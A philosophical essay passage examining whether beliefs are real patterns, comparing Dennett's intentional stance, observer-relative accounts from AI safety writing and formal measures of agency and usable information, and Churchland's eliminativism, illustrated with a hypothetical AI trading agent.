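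In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) notes that no program can compute the length of the shortest description for every string. In practice, one compares candidate descriptions by adding the length of a rule to the length of the corrections it needs. His example is the string 0110111001101110. If we ignore the words of the instruction, "repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two wrong, for a total of 10, while copying the string takes 16. (He counts one bit per error, which is too few, because a correction must also specify where the error is.) The second rule gives the shortest description of the three he lists, but the string is exactly 01101110 written twice, which takes 8 bits and needs no corrections. Producing a short description shows that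 a pattern exists, but failing to find one is usually only weak evidence that there is none.

This is a problem for Dennett's own frame F. He used a computer's "random" numbers for the noise, and he says in a footnote that a little subroutine generates them. Anyone who had the subroutine and its starting number could reproduce every wrong dot. Frame F may therefore have a description shorter than its 900-bit bitmap, and a much larger frame made the same way would certainly have one shorter than its own bitmap, although Dennett treats the pattern in F as gone. Some later measures of structure count only what an observer with a given amount of computing power could find. The numbers that language models use to pick their words are usually generated this way too, so an engineer may be able to predict choices that look random to a user.

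### The chess computer in the Game of Life

Dennett's next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. Time advances in ticks, and a cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbors are on now. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on, whatever it was before. Otherwise it will be off.

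This world has no other physics, but some arrangements of cells behave in surprising ways. Three cells in a row turn into a column of three, then back into a row, and so on forever. A group of five cells called a glider returns to its original shape every four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal. It is natural to say that the glider has moved, although no cell has. Another arrangement, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Predictions about gliders and eaters are only usually right, because stray debris can break them.

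One can in principle use such parts to build a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can run any program, including a chess program. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a machine that contained such a computer and could copy itself would need about 10^13 cells. The machine would be 3 kilometers across on a screen with cells a millimeter wide, and a viewer far enough away to see all of it would see only a hazy glow. Dennett asks us to imagine something like this playing chess against itself.

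An observer could predict what the chess computer will do by applying the rule to every cell. Dennett supposes that a move takes a few hundred thousand ticks, so she would have to apply the rule on the order of 10^18 times. If she makes no mistakes, her prediction is certain to be right. She could instead treat the streams of gliders as symbols and work out what the Turing machine will do next. This takes far less work, but she still has to follow the chess program step by step, and her prediction will fail if debris breaks the machine. Or she could look at the position on the board and work out the best move. Suppose it is for the rook to take the queen. If she knows how the machine encodes moves, she can predict which stream of gliders will come out. A person could do this in her head, but the prediction will be wrong if the program plays badly.

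The only physics in this world is a rule that anyone who can count to eight can apply. Nothing is hidden and nothing happens by chance, so any observer with enough time can predict everything perfectly from the rule. In principle, we can predict the chess computer from its physics, just as Nozick's Martians can predict us from ours. It would be odd to conclude that the machine isn't playing chess, or that it plays chess only for people who are too slow to do the calculation. A computer that applied the rule a trillion times a second could do the calculation in about twelve days, and switching it on would not change the game.

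The example is a good argument against the idea that perfect physical knowledge makes a higher-level pattern disappear. It doesn't show that the chess-playing machine has beliefs, since someone could agree that the chess moves are real and still think that the machine "wants" to win only figuratively.

### Jones and Brown

The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses the simple bar code and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has noticed a regularity in what Jones calls noise, and he uses a much more complicated rule that is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Brown tells Jones that Brown's pattern is "more real". Jones answers that he would be broke if his own pattern were an illusion.

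Suppose that Jones is wrong a third of the time and that both men bet a dollar at even odds. On average, Jones wins 33 cents a bet and Brown wins 90. But if Jones can place three bets in the time it takes Brown to work out one, Jones earns slightly more. Brown needs about 258 bits to list the exceptions in a 900-dot frame and Jones needs 826, so Brown's full description, rule plus exceptions, is shorter as long as his rule is no more than about 570 bits longer than Jones's. Brown could therefore have the shorter description while Jones makes more money, because description length doesn't measure how long a description takes to use.

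We can think of Jones as a human interpreter and Brown as a superhuman one. Jones says that the trading agent believes profits are up and wants to make money, so it will buy General Motors. He can't say whether it will order 400 shares or 500. Brown has studied the agent's activations and can usually predict the number as well. Dennett thinks that both have found real patterns and that each can reasonably keep his own. He gives the same answer to Paul Churchland, who predicted that neuroscience would replace belief talk. Dennett says a more detailed theory would explain more of the noise, but it might be so hard to use that nobody would want it.

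This reply is less convincing when Brown is a Martian. Jones's method is worth using because calculation takes time, and for Nozick's Martians it takes almost none. A Martian could place as many bets as Jones and win them all. It would be wrong to deny that Jones's pattern exists, since Jones does get rich, but it could go without using the pattern and make no mistake. The compression test therefore supports Dennett's claim that the pattern is objective, but it gives an exact predictor no reason to use the pattern.

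Dennett also uses Jones and Brown to show that two interpreters can both attribute beliefs and still disagree. Each has a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The theories mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones may have been right in just as many of their other disagreements, and there may be no pattern in their successes that either could use to improve his theory. Dennett says there would then be no further fact about which theory describes Ella's real beliefs. He still thinks Jones should give up his theory if he has to claim that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then explain why she thought that.

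Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because Jones and Brown would make different bets, whereas converting Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't change what weather anyone expects.

Such a tie would be easier to break with a language model than with Ella. Researchers can give the same model thousands of slightly different situations, starting it from the same state each time, so two theories of what it believes would have to agree over a very long record to stay tied. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* notes a proof by James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi that, for a random process, there is essentially only one smallest model that predicts as well as the past data allow. But Jones and Brown have both given up some accuracy to keep their theories usable, so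 the proof doesn't tell us which theory to prefer.

### How much the definition lets in

In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, the philosopher James McAllister (2026) argues that compression cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones. He begins from the fact that we can write any set of data as any pattern we like plus whatever is left over. Scientists often find several patterns in one set of measurements. Sea level, for example, bulges by about 20 kilometers at the equator because the Earth rotates. It also has broad hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity, so the sea stands about 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Smaller differences include the 20 centimeters between the two ends of the Panama Canal. Someone interested only in the bulge would treat the rest as noise.

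Dennett could agree so far. But McAllister objects that how well a pattern compresses the data depends partly on the noise, which is unrelated to the pattern. Suppose a real cause produces pattern P, and Q is a bogus pattern in the same data. We could keep the cause of P and change everything else that affects the measurements until Q gave the shorter description. P would then fail the compression test, even though its cause had not changed. McAllister concludes that no test can separate real patterns from bogus ones, and that every pattern is evidence of something in the world.

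If someone arranges the other causes so that the data closely follow Q, however, the match is no longer an accident, and it seems wrong to keep calling Q bogus. Dennett's test also excludes a great deal. A random arrangement of 900 dots takes 900 bits to state, so it can't shorten the description of a frame. McAllister is right that enough noise can hide a real cause, but this shows that there can be causes without detectable patterns, as in frame F, not that all patterns are equally real. If they were, the Martians would miss a real pattern when they ignored our beliefs, but both they and we would also miss infinitely many others, and it would be hard to see why this one mattered. Millhouse, an editor of the book in which the essay appeared, recalls in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that Dennett had planned to respond to each chapter but died before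 he could.

A record of the lectern's position over a year compresses almost perfectly, because one can say where it is and add that it stays there. The lectern's behavior therefore has a real pattern, though a very simple one. So the compression test can show that a pattern is real, but not that it is a pattern of belief. To show that, Dennett still needs the requirement that belief talk should generate many different predictions. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks it is a mistake to expect the bare definition of a pattern to decide which examples are worth having. In her view, critics who invent perverse patterns that fit the definition misunderstand its purpose.

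One could make the test stricter by asking whether a pattern is useful, as the philosopher of physics David Wallace does in *Everett and Structure*. Under what he calls "Dennett's criterion", a pattern is real to the extent that theories which include it explain and predict well. Physicists accept quasi-particles (disturbances in a crystal that behave like particles) on these grounds. This version would exclude the lectern's beliefs and the lost sock center. But Nozick would ask whom the theory has to be useful to, and if the answer is "us", the Martians could disagree. Defining patterns by description length avoids that question but admits patterns that nobody cares about.

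### What a list of beliefs compresses

Millhouse raises a more basic difficulty in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022). Dennett notices that high-level models are much simpler than low-level ones, and he treats the simpler models as compressed records of the system's detailed behavior. Millhouse argues that data scientists' actual practice makes this view hard to maintain and undermines the usual argument for real patterns.

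The chess computer shows why one might doubt that the intentional stance compresses data. A full record of the grid during one move would contain on the order of 10^18 bits. The starting position and Conway's rule determine all of it and take about 10^13 bits, or fewer if one describes the layout in terms of repeated parts. The physical stance therefore already compresses the record enormously. "It will play the best move" does not make the description any shorter, because nobody could work out the state of a single cell from it without a great deal of other information. It mainly saves time. When Dennett calls the scale of compression "stupendous", he is comparing a moment's thought with trillions of calculations, not the lengths of two descriptions.

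Attributing beliefs to the chess computer does compress the record of its moves. Suppose there are 30 legal moves and the intentional stance rules out 90 percent of them, which Dennett thinks is typical. Recording which of the remaining three the machine chose then takes about 1.6 bits, compared with about 4.9 bits without the stance. But this saves bits only for someone who has already described what the machine does as chess.

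The same holds for a neural network. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) reports that researchers could not readily compress networks that classify everyday images below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that systems with a broader range of abilities should be even harder to compress. A page of beliefs could not be a compressed copy of a language model, but it could be a good summary of the model's answers. Suppose we ask the trading agent 1,000 yes-or-no questions about General Motors, and it answers yes half the time. Recording the answers one by one takes 1,000 bits. If a list of the agent's beliefs predicts 90 percent of the answers, recording the exceptions takes about 469 bits. There is then a real pattern of belief in the answers if we can state the list in fewer than 531 bits.

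An engineer who reruns the model needs no list of exceptions, but her description consists of the model's weights. If there are 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, it is 1.6 trillion bits long. A plain transcript, at 8 bits per character, reaches that length only after the model has written 200 billion characters. The list of beliefs is by far the shorter description of any ordinary amount of conversation, though the weights might be shorter for everything that a popular model ever writes.

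This is one way to understand the difference between a human and a superhuman interpreter. An interpreter with a few hundred answers should prefer a short list of beliefs, even if she could read all the weights, because she has too little data to justify anything longer. With trillions of answers, she could justify a theory much more detailed than any list of beliefs.

### How simple the mapping is

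Millhouse also criticizes Dennett for ignoring the work it takes to find the pattern in the system. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where he was then a researcher, Millhouse illustrated this with an experiment in which scientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that seemed to track social perspective-taking. The measurements were real, but they could count as evidence of thought only under an interpretation. In his view, the more complex the interpretation needed, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

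He had worked out a version of this idea in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019). To say that an object computes something, one needs a mapping from its physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and another from the machine's inputs to things one can do to the object. The mappings must also hold in hypothetical cases, so if a different input would have changed the machine's answer, doing the corresponding thing to the object would have to produce a state that maps to the new answer. When two interpretations meet this condition, the one with the simpler mapping is better. Mappings tend to be simple when the physical states that stand for the same thing resemble one another and differ from those that stand for something else.

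A rock warming in the sun could be described as playing chess if someone recorded its temperature every second and made a table pairing the first reading with the first move of a famous game, the second reading with the second move, and so on. But all of the chess would be in the table, which would have to grow with every move and would not show what the rock would have done if its opponent had played differently. In contrast, one fixed code translates the Life computer's gliders into moves in every game it could play.

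This gives Dennett a better answer to Nozick than compression alone. A Martian can calculate faster than we can, but that doesn't make the rock's table shorter or the code for the Life computer longer. The lengths depend somewhat on the language they are written in, but not on how clever the interpreter is. It is harder to say how the test would come out for people, because nobody has written down a mapping from the particles in a stockbroker to his beliefs or knows how long it would be.

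Researchers can try this with a neural network. Suppose that a layer of the trading agent has 4,000 activations, and that a weighted sum of them is high when the agent acts as if profits are up and low when it doesn't. If each weight takes 16 bits, the mapping takes 64,000 bits. A table that recorded "up" or "not up" for each situation would take one bit per situation, so it would be longer than the mapping if there were more than 64,000 situations. If the sum also worked in new situations, and if changing it made the agent cancel its order and correct what it had told clients, it would be a good candidate for a real pattern of belief. A complicated formula that fitted only the cases its inventor had looked at would be more like the salmon.

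But a belief may not need a simple mapping inside the network. The philosopher Jerry Fodor expected the pattern of our beliefs to reappear, with less noise, as structures in the brain. Dennett disagreed and made a second set of frames to explain why. He scattered dots so that they were densest around five evenly spaced lines. Then he repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at a random spot and gave all three dots the majority color. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although the process had no "ten black, ten white" rule. Dennett thought beliefs might similarly seem sharper than whatever produces them, partly because we report them in separate words.

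A language model might therefore answer questions and act just as if it believed that profits were up, even though no weighted sum or other short formula picked out the belief from its activations. Such a model does badly on Millhouse's test when the test is applied to its activations, but well when it is applied to its words and orders, because the mapping is then the one that any English speaker uses to understand anyone else. Dennett would look at the words and orders. In his view, beliefs are "quite real enough to call real" as long as belief talk predicts what such a system is disposed to do.

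## The observer-relative answer: belief depends on the predictor's limits

Suppose the users of the trading agent can predict it only by attributing beliefs about General Motors to it. An engineer with better tools can predict it from its weights and activations, and attributing beliefs to it would not improve her predictions. On the observer-relative answer, the agent is a believer for the users and a mechanism for the engineer, and neither is mistaken. Nozick found that kind of result intolerable, but many ordinary words are relative in this way. Chocolate can be a poison for dogs but not for people without contradiction, because a substance is a poison only relative to some creature. If "believer" is relative in the same way, people can be believers for one another and mechanisms for the Martians.

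### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* gives an everyday version of the case. McCarthy wrote that people often know something about a thermostat that they can best express in intentional terms, even though repairmen use only the design and physical stances. Suppose the heating runs all day because somebody hung the thermostat beside a drafty door. A member of the household can say that the thermostat thinks the house is cold. The rest of the family then knows what it will keep doing and how to stop it, and she doesn't need to know how it measures temperature. A repairman who takes the cover off can say much more, but hers is the most useful way to express what she knows.

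The repairman in this story is no cleverer than the family, but he has looked inside. McCarthy's point is therefore about information, whereas Nozick's Martians differ from us in both how much they know and how much they can calculate. Both kinds of limit matter for AI systems. A user who sees only the trading agent's messages has less information than an engineer who can read its activations, even though the two may be equally intelligent and have equally fast computers.

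McCarthy also thought that Dennett set too strict a standard for having beliefs. He suspected that one can sometimes attribute beliefs without attributing goals, and he compared Dennett's strictness to starting the number system at 2 to convince skeptics that numbers are useful. He placed the thermostat at level 1 or perhaps 2.

McCarthy's remark that intentional concepts have meaning only in approximate theories suggests a reply to Nozick. When we push such a concept beyond the limits of its theory, McCarthy wrote, we can't tell from our common understanding how to extend it, and we have to improvise. The Martians may be well beyond those limits. If so, "Are people believers from the Martians' point of view?" might have no answer until somebody decides how to extend the word "believer". This is weaker than the observer-relative view, on which the answer is no. McCarthy never wrote that the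 thermostat has no beliefs for the repairman, and he wanted more work on how beliefs are physically represented, which would be an odd request if he thought they existed only relative to an observer.

### Optimizers and agents in AI safety writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, came closer to Nozick's conclusion in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He proposed a measure of how strongly a process steers the world toward outcomes it prefers. Count the possible outcomes that rank at least as high in its preferences as the actual one, divide by the total number of possible outcomes, and take the negative base-2 logarithm. If one in a million possible outcomes ranks that high, the process has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power.

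We usually have to infer the preferences from the behavior, so it is easy to invent preferences that fit any outcome. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking string, one could say that a mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's test is whether a message stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is would shorten the description of what happens next. A message about the coin would have to include the whole string, so it wouldn't make the description any shorter. He presents this as a criterion for when to take the intentional stance, and it is close to Dennett's compression test.

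Yudkowsky then adds a second condition, that no better description lets us avoid talk of optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, we can just say so without mentioning what the coin wants. He calls this "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one", since a sufficiently powerful mind might model the regularities of our brains like the moving parts of a machine and not need the intentional stance. In an earlier post, *Optimization*, he notes that a human playing the chess computer Deep Blue finds it much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves or the final position. With a billiard shot, we usually have to work out the balls' paths to predict where they will end up.

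The second condition depends on the observer, but the measurement in bits mostly doesn't. Once we fix the preferences and a way of counting outcomes, a one-in-a-million result counts as 20 bits for a Martian too. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that, on Yudkowsky's reasoning, playing checkers needs no optimization now that a program's play is provably correct. Another reader answered that a problem may still need optimization even if someone already has the solution. The second reader seems right, because how much a process has achieved is a separate question from whether a particular observer needs to think about its goals.

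The fullest statement of the observer-relative view in this literature is jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. It argues that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, though how well the intentional stance models the system from a given observer's point of view is an objective fact. Suppose a future language model seems very agent-like when given a certain prompt, and nobody can explain this from its training or its circuits. According to jbkjr, the model with that prompt then really is an agent. If we came to understand its workings well enough to predict it better without the intentional stance, it would stop seeming like an agent, although we might still describe it as one to save time.

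The post offers this as an exposition of Dennett, but it attributes Nozick's conclusion about the Martians to him. It presents the Martians as showing that having beliefs is partly relative to the observer, whereas Dennett used them to argue that they would miss something. The post also reports his claim that there are objective patterns in what people do.

In a summary written for the Alignment Newsletter and posted in the comments on jbkjr's post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that a system is an agent relative to an observer if the observer's most predictive model of it includes goals and beliefs. Human beings may therefore not be agents to superintelligent Martians. Shah adds that a system usually cannot model itself in full detail, so it makes sense for it to use the intentional stance on itself as an approximation. This partly answers Nozick's objection, because each of us would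 still be a believer from our own point of view even if the Martians arrived. The same might be true of an AI system that had to predict itself, however well its engineers understood it.

In the same discussion, Shah asked *why* the intentional strategy predicts a system well. Suppose that everything the trading agent has done so far fits the description that it wants to make money for its clients. That gives us no particular reason to trust the description in a crash unlike anything the agent has seen. jbkjr replied that we can require the description to work in new situations too, and that one which does will have to mirror whatever causes the behavior. Shah agreed. But then the answer depends partly on the system itself, because what causes the agent's behavior doesn't depend on who is watching.

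The other objection comes from dxu, in the LessWrong discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. Another commenter had written that there is never an observer-independent fact about whether one thing "is" another. dxu replied that if I could never be certain that the sky is blue, it would not follow that there is no fact about its color. This is a good reply to anyone who draws conclusions about the nature of agents from the limits of our knowledge. It does not refute someone who thinks "agent" is a relative term, like "poison", but they need a reason for thinking so, and the fact that observers differ in what they can predict is not enough.

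### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into something one can calculate. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A "device" description is a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs. An "agent" description specifies something the system is trying to maximize and predicts that it will usually do what is best for that purpose. An artificial observer starts with equal probabilities for the two kinds, watches what the system does, and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence:

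P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behavior under the agent descriptions, averaged over the possible goals. The observer gives more weight to goals she considered more likely beforehand. M_d is the corresponding average over device descriptions.

A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, picks a good move without searching ahead, so it merely reacts to the board. But describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

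In the experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons, which are its possible goals. A device's move depends only on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 3 × 10^14 different rules. Both kinds of description allow for some mistakes. The table gives a penalty for each kind, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so a lower penalty means a better prediction. The difference between the penalties gives the odds.

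| What the triangle did | Penalty as device | Penalty as agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | over 250 million to 1 for device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon (the shortest path was 36) | 83.5 | 72.0 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | about 12 to 1 for device |
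| Changed destination, if the observer assumes one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | about a trillion to 1 for device |
| Changed destination, if the observer allows for changes of goal | 64.5 | 30.3 | about 700 trillion to 1 for agent |

The last two rows describe the same path. The triangle heads for one balloon, turns around before reaching it and goes to another. An observer whose agent descriptions all have a single fixed goal will be almost certain that the triangle is a device, while one who has also considered that agents can change their minds will be almost certain that it is an agent. This is a clear case of observer-relativity, but it doesn't favor Nozick, because the observer who sees an agent is the one with more hypotheses. Arguably, the first observer was also simply wrong.

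Orseau and colleagues tested goals much more than beliefs. Their general framework lets an agent be mistaken about its surroundings and learn from experience, but in the grid tests the observer works out the best moves from the true map. The triangle never goes to where a balloon used to be. McGregor, timorl and Virgo's later framework does use beliefs, but it does not give odds.

We can also apply the 2018 framework to an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could consider every device that a computer program could describe, and give a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, however long it takes to run. Some of these programs would contain a general-purpose planner and a goal for it to pursue, so we can also describe any agent as a device if we lengthen the description to include the planner. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the odds in favor of "agent" can never exceed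 about 2^1,000 to 1, however long the observer watches. In this sense, the distinction between agent and device matters less to an unlimited observer, although the limit on the odds is enormous.

This observer still relies on goals, because the device that matches the agent description is a planner with a goal inside it. She has moved the intentional description into the machine under a different label. The result would support Nozick better if that device were a list of particles.

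If we instead count running time against device programs, they lose this advantage. But Orseau and colleagues point out that the computation agent descriptions use for planning isn't counted, so now nearly everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalizing the length of goals more heavily, for example by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. They also mention starting probabilities that depend on the observer's own computing limits and background knowledge. Nobody has shown that any of these choices is right, so a verdict of "agent" in a close case partly reflects which one we make.

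The intentional stance also takes work to use. A beginner who knows that a program "wants to win at go" can predict who will win, but only a strong player can use that to predict the next move. Dennett noted in 1971 that he might fail to predict a chess computer because it was better than he was at finding the best move. So an interpreter who becomes more capable should at first get more out of the intentional stance, because she can work out in greater detail what a rational agent would do. Only an interpreter who can easily trace the mechanism has reason to drop the stance. The observer-relative answer therefore doesn't support the idea that anything cleverer than a human would stop seeing believers. A bounded interpreter with superhuman skill at go might see purposes in AlphaGo's moves that we miss.

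### Structure for a limited observer

Under Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, regardless of computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a case where this seems wrong, in which we have intercepted an enemy's encrypted messages. In standard information theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To anyone else, they are nearly worthless. Dennett gave a similar example in 1971, of a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. He wrote that the sheik possesses the information in it in one sense, but not in the sense we need when we predict what someone will do.

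To define usable information, we first choose a set V of the prediction methods that the observer is able to use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens) that any method in V can achieve in predicting Y without help. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing X. The usable information that X gives about Y is the difference:

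I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this equals the usual measure, Claude Shannon's mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) therefore calls usable information "an observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". One difference is that computation can create usable information. For example, everyone except an unlimited observer can learn a lot when a message is decrypted.

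A neural network can hide information in the same way without encryption. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a network may encode something in such a roundabout form that the total information is high but the usable information is low. Suppose that two of the trading agent's activations are each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and that the agent acts as if profits are up exactly when the two match. An interpreter who can only add up weighted activations gets 0 bits about this, because each activation is positive equally often whether or not the two match, and no weighted sum helps. An interpreter who can multiply the two numbers gets the full 1 bit. The first interpreter might report that the agent has no internal record of profits, because she can't use the one it has.

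Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate what a limited observer can learn from what looks like noise to her. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the program P* for which this total is smallest:

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The first part is the number of bits needed to state the program. For P*, this number is called the epiplexity of the data, and it measures the structure that an observer with that time limit can extract. The second part, called time-bounded entropy, is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. More time never increases the smallest total, but it can change how the total divides between structure and noise.

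Computer-made "random" numbers, like the noise in Dennett's frame F, are a good test case because they are computed from a short starting number, the seed. Suppose a good generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. Someone with the seed can describe the whole sequence using those 128 bits and the generator's program, which might take another 2,000. Someone without it could try every seed, but there are about 3 × 10^38 of them, and checking a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the seed, the output of such a generator has almost as much entropy as it has bits, and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that generators this good exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The sequence has no pattern for an observer with that limit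 on computing time, although it is trivial for one who can find the seed.

By Dennett's definition, the sequence contains a real pattern for every observer, but on the resource-limited measure it contains one only for the stronger observer. This example counts against the simple idea that the Martians see less than we do, because the weaker observer is the one who misses the pattern.

The Game of Life is closer to Nozick's case. An observer with unlimited computing power can run Conway's rule from the starting position. Finzi and colleagues argue that a limited observer will do better by learning what kinds of objects there are and how they behave. Her model will contain more structure than the rule that produced the data, including gliders, which are absent from the unlimited observer's best description. If beliefs are to human behavior what gliders are to the grid, something we describe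 as a believer could be a mere mechanism to the Martians. We could prove this, and neither side would be mistaken.

Epiplexity doesn't fully answer the question about belief, because it measures how many bits of structure the best program contains but not what that structure represents. To find out whether part of the program stands for a belief, somebody would have to interpret the program, which raises the original question again, this time about the program.

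### Dennett's rejoinder and the resource budget

Dennett's first reply to Nozick was that the intentional stance is optional but its success is an objective fact. Dennett wrote in 1971 that one can refuse to adopt it toward a chess computer "and accept its checkmates". The observer-relative measures support this claim. Whether the best program under a given time limit is 500 or 5,000 bits long is a mathematical fact, which someone with more time can also discover. Similarly, a person who has the seed can see that the sequence is patternless for those who lack it.

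We could therefore state, with every attribution of belief, the limits on the observer's computing time, memory and data. A system would be a believer relative to given limits if the most predictive description an observer could find and use within them attributes beliefs to it. We and the Martians could then agree that people are believers relative to human limits but not relative to Martian ones. The lectern would not be a believer relative to any limits, because predicting that it stays where it is always takes fewer resources than using a story about what it wants. The thermostat might be a believer relative to the family's limits but not the repairman's. Once the limits were stated, Dennett and his observer-relative opponents would no longer disagree about these cases.

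They would still disagree about what "believes" means when nobody mentions a budget, which is how people nearly always use the word. On the observer-relative view, the speaker's own budget counts. Dennett's view is closer to saying that a system is a believer if there is *some* budget at which attributing beliefs to it predicts its behavior reliably, in many different ways, and better than any other available method. If engineers found a better way to predict the trading agent, the observer-relative view would imply that it no longer had beliefs for them, even though its weights hadn't changed. On Dennett's view, it would still be a believer, and the engineers would have learned something new about it.

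One way to choose is to look at what people say once they can predict better. In the comments on jbkjr's post, Chris Leong mentions a metal ball that seems to act like an agent because a magnet is moving it. Someone who hadn't noticed the magnet might predict the ball best by supposing that it wanted to get somewhere. When she found the magnet, she would say that she had been wrong, and would be unlikely to say that the ball had been an agent for her until then. People who discover the seed that generated a sequence likewise say that it was never really random. If "agent" and "random" meant "agent for me" and "random for me", these people would have no reason to retract what they said before.

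People who learn Conway's rule, on the other hand, don't take back what they said about gliders, but say they now know what gliders are made of. Belief seems more like the glider than the magnet. A neuroscientist who could trace every step from a friend's ear to her reply would probably still think the friend believed what she said. That favors Dennett's use of the word "belief", at least for people. The case of language models is less clear, because users already disagree about whether to attribute beliefs to them, and some may take back the attribution when they learn the mechanism, as people do with the magnet.

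## The replacement answer: a better vocabulary than belief

According to the replacement answer, a superhuman interpreter would give up the word "belief" because it had found a better high-level description of people and machines, one about as short as ours and right more often. It still wouldn't need to compute every detail of what anyone does. Our talk of beliefs would turn out to be a failed theory. This claim is stronger than the observer-relative one because it implies that the users who attribute beliefs to the trading agent are wrong.

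### Churchland's case against folk psychology

Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), the best-known defense of this view, appeared in the same year as *True Believers*. Churchland argued that ordinary talk of beliefs and desires is an empirical theory, which he called folk psychology, and that this theory is radically false. He expected neuroscience to replace it, not to explain why it is true.

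Churchland counts folk psychology as a theory because it explains behavior with rough laws. One such law is that a person who believes p, and believes that if p then q, will believe q unless she is confused or distracted. He compares this to the gas law, which gives a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and quantity unless the pressure or density is very high. The law about belief relates propositions, such as that Tom is tall, instead of numbers. Like Dennett, Churchland imagines a Martian, which could "justly ascribe to us the familiar run of mental states" although its own psychology was very different. The Martian would ascribe these states because the laws explain our behavior, so it would have good reason to stop once it had better laws.

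Folk psychology does not explain sleep, mental illness, or how a running fielder catches a fly ball. It does especially badly with learning. A baby has to learn how to form and store beliefs, and it can't do that by forming and storing beliefs. Folk psychology also has a poor history. People once explained the wind and the sea by their moods, but now explain only the higher animals this way. Churchland thinks we still explain people hardly better than Sophocles did. He adds that the theory fits badly with biology and neuroscience.

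Some of these complaints are weaker than others. Nobody uses beliefs to explain sleep, just as nobody uses economics to explain digestion. We would also expect people to stop attributing beliefs to the wind and the sea as they learned where the intentional strategy works, and Dennett would say the same about the lectern. The point about learning is stronger, because it suggests that something more basic than belief underlies much of what a mind does, and a theory of that might also explain what beliefs explain.

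One could answer that beliefs are abstract states, defined by what they do rather than what they are made of, so no discovery about neurons could discredit them. Churchland replies that people could have used this defense for any "haywire network of internal states". He also accepts that the right theory of the mind may be abstract, so his argument applies to machines as well as brains, although he wrote about neuroscience.

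A more common objection is that he refutes himself, since he can't assert that there are no beliefs without believing it. He compares this to telling someone who denies the existence of vital spirit that they must be dead, because only things with vital spirit are alive. The comparison also weakens Dennett's argument that the Martians must see themselves as believers. They must have some way to describe their own observing and predicting, but if a better theory exists, they could use its terms.

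### An utterance as a projection

Churchland imagines a future theory that treats a brain's state at a given moment as a set of "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how they move and interact. On this theory, a sentence someone sincerely asserts is a one-dimensional projection of such a solid, produced by the brain's language areas. Like a shadow, it carries real information about the solid but loses most of the detail. Folk psychology is built out of sentences, so it would be a theory of these projections.

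Suppose the trading agent's state regarding General Motors consists of five numbers with ten distinguishable values each, which makes 100,000 possible states. The agent might answer "yes" to "Are profits up?" in half of them. It buys at once in some of those 50,000 states and waits for a second source in others. Someone who hears only the "yes" can't tell which it will do.

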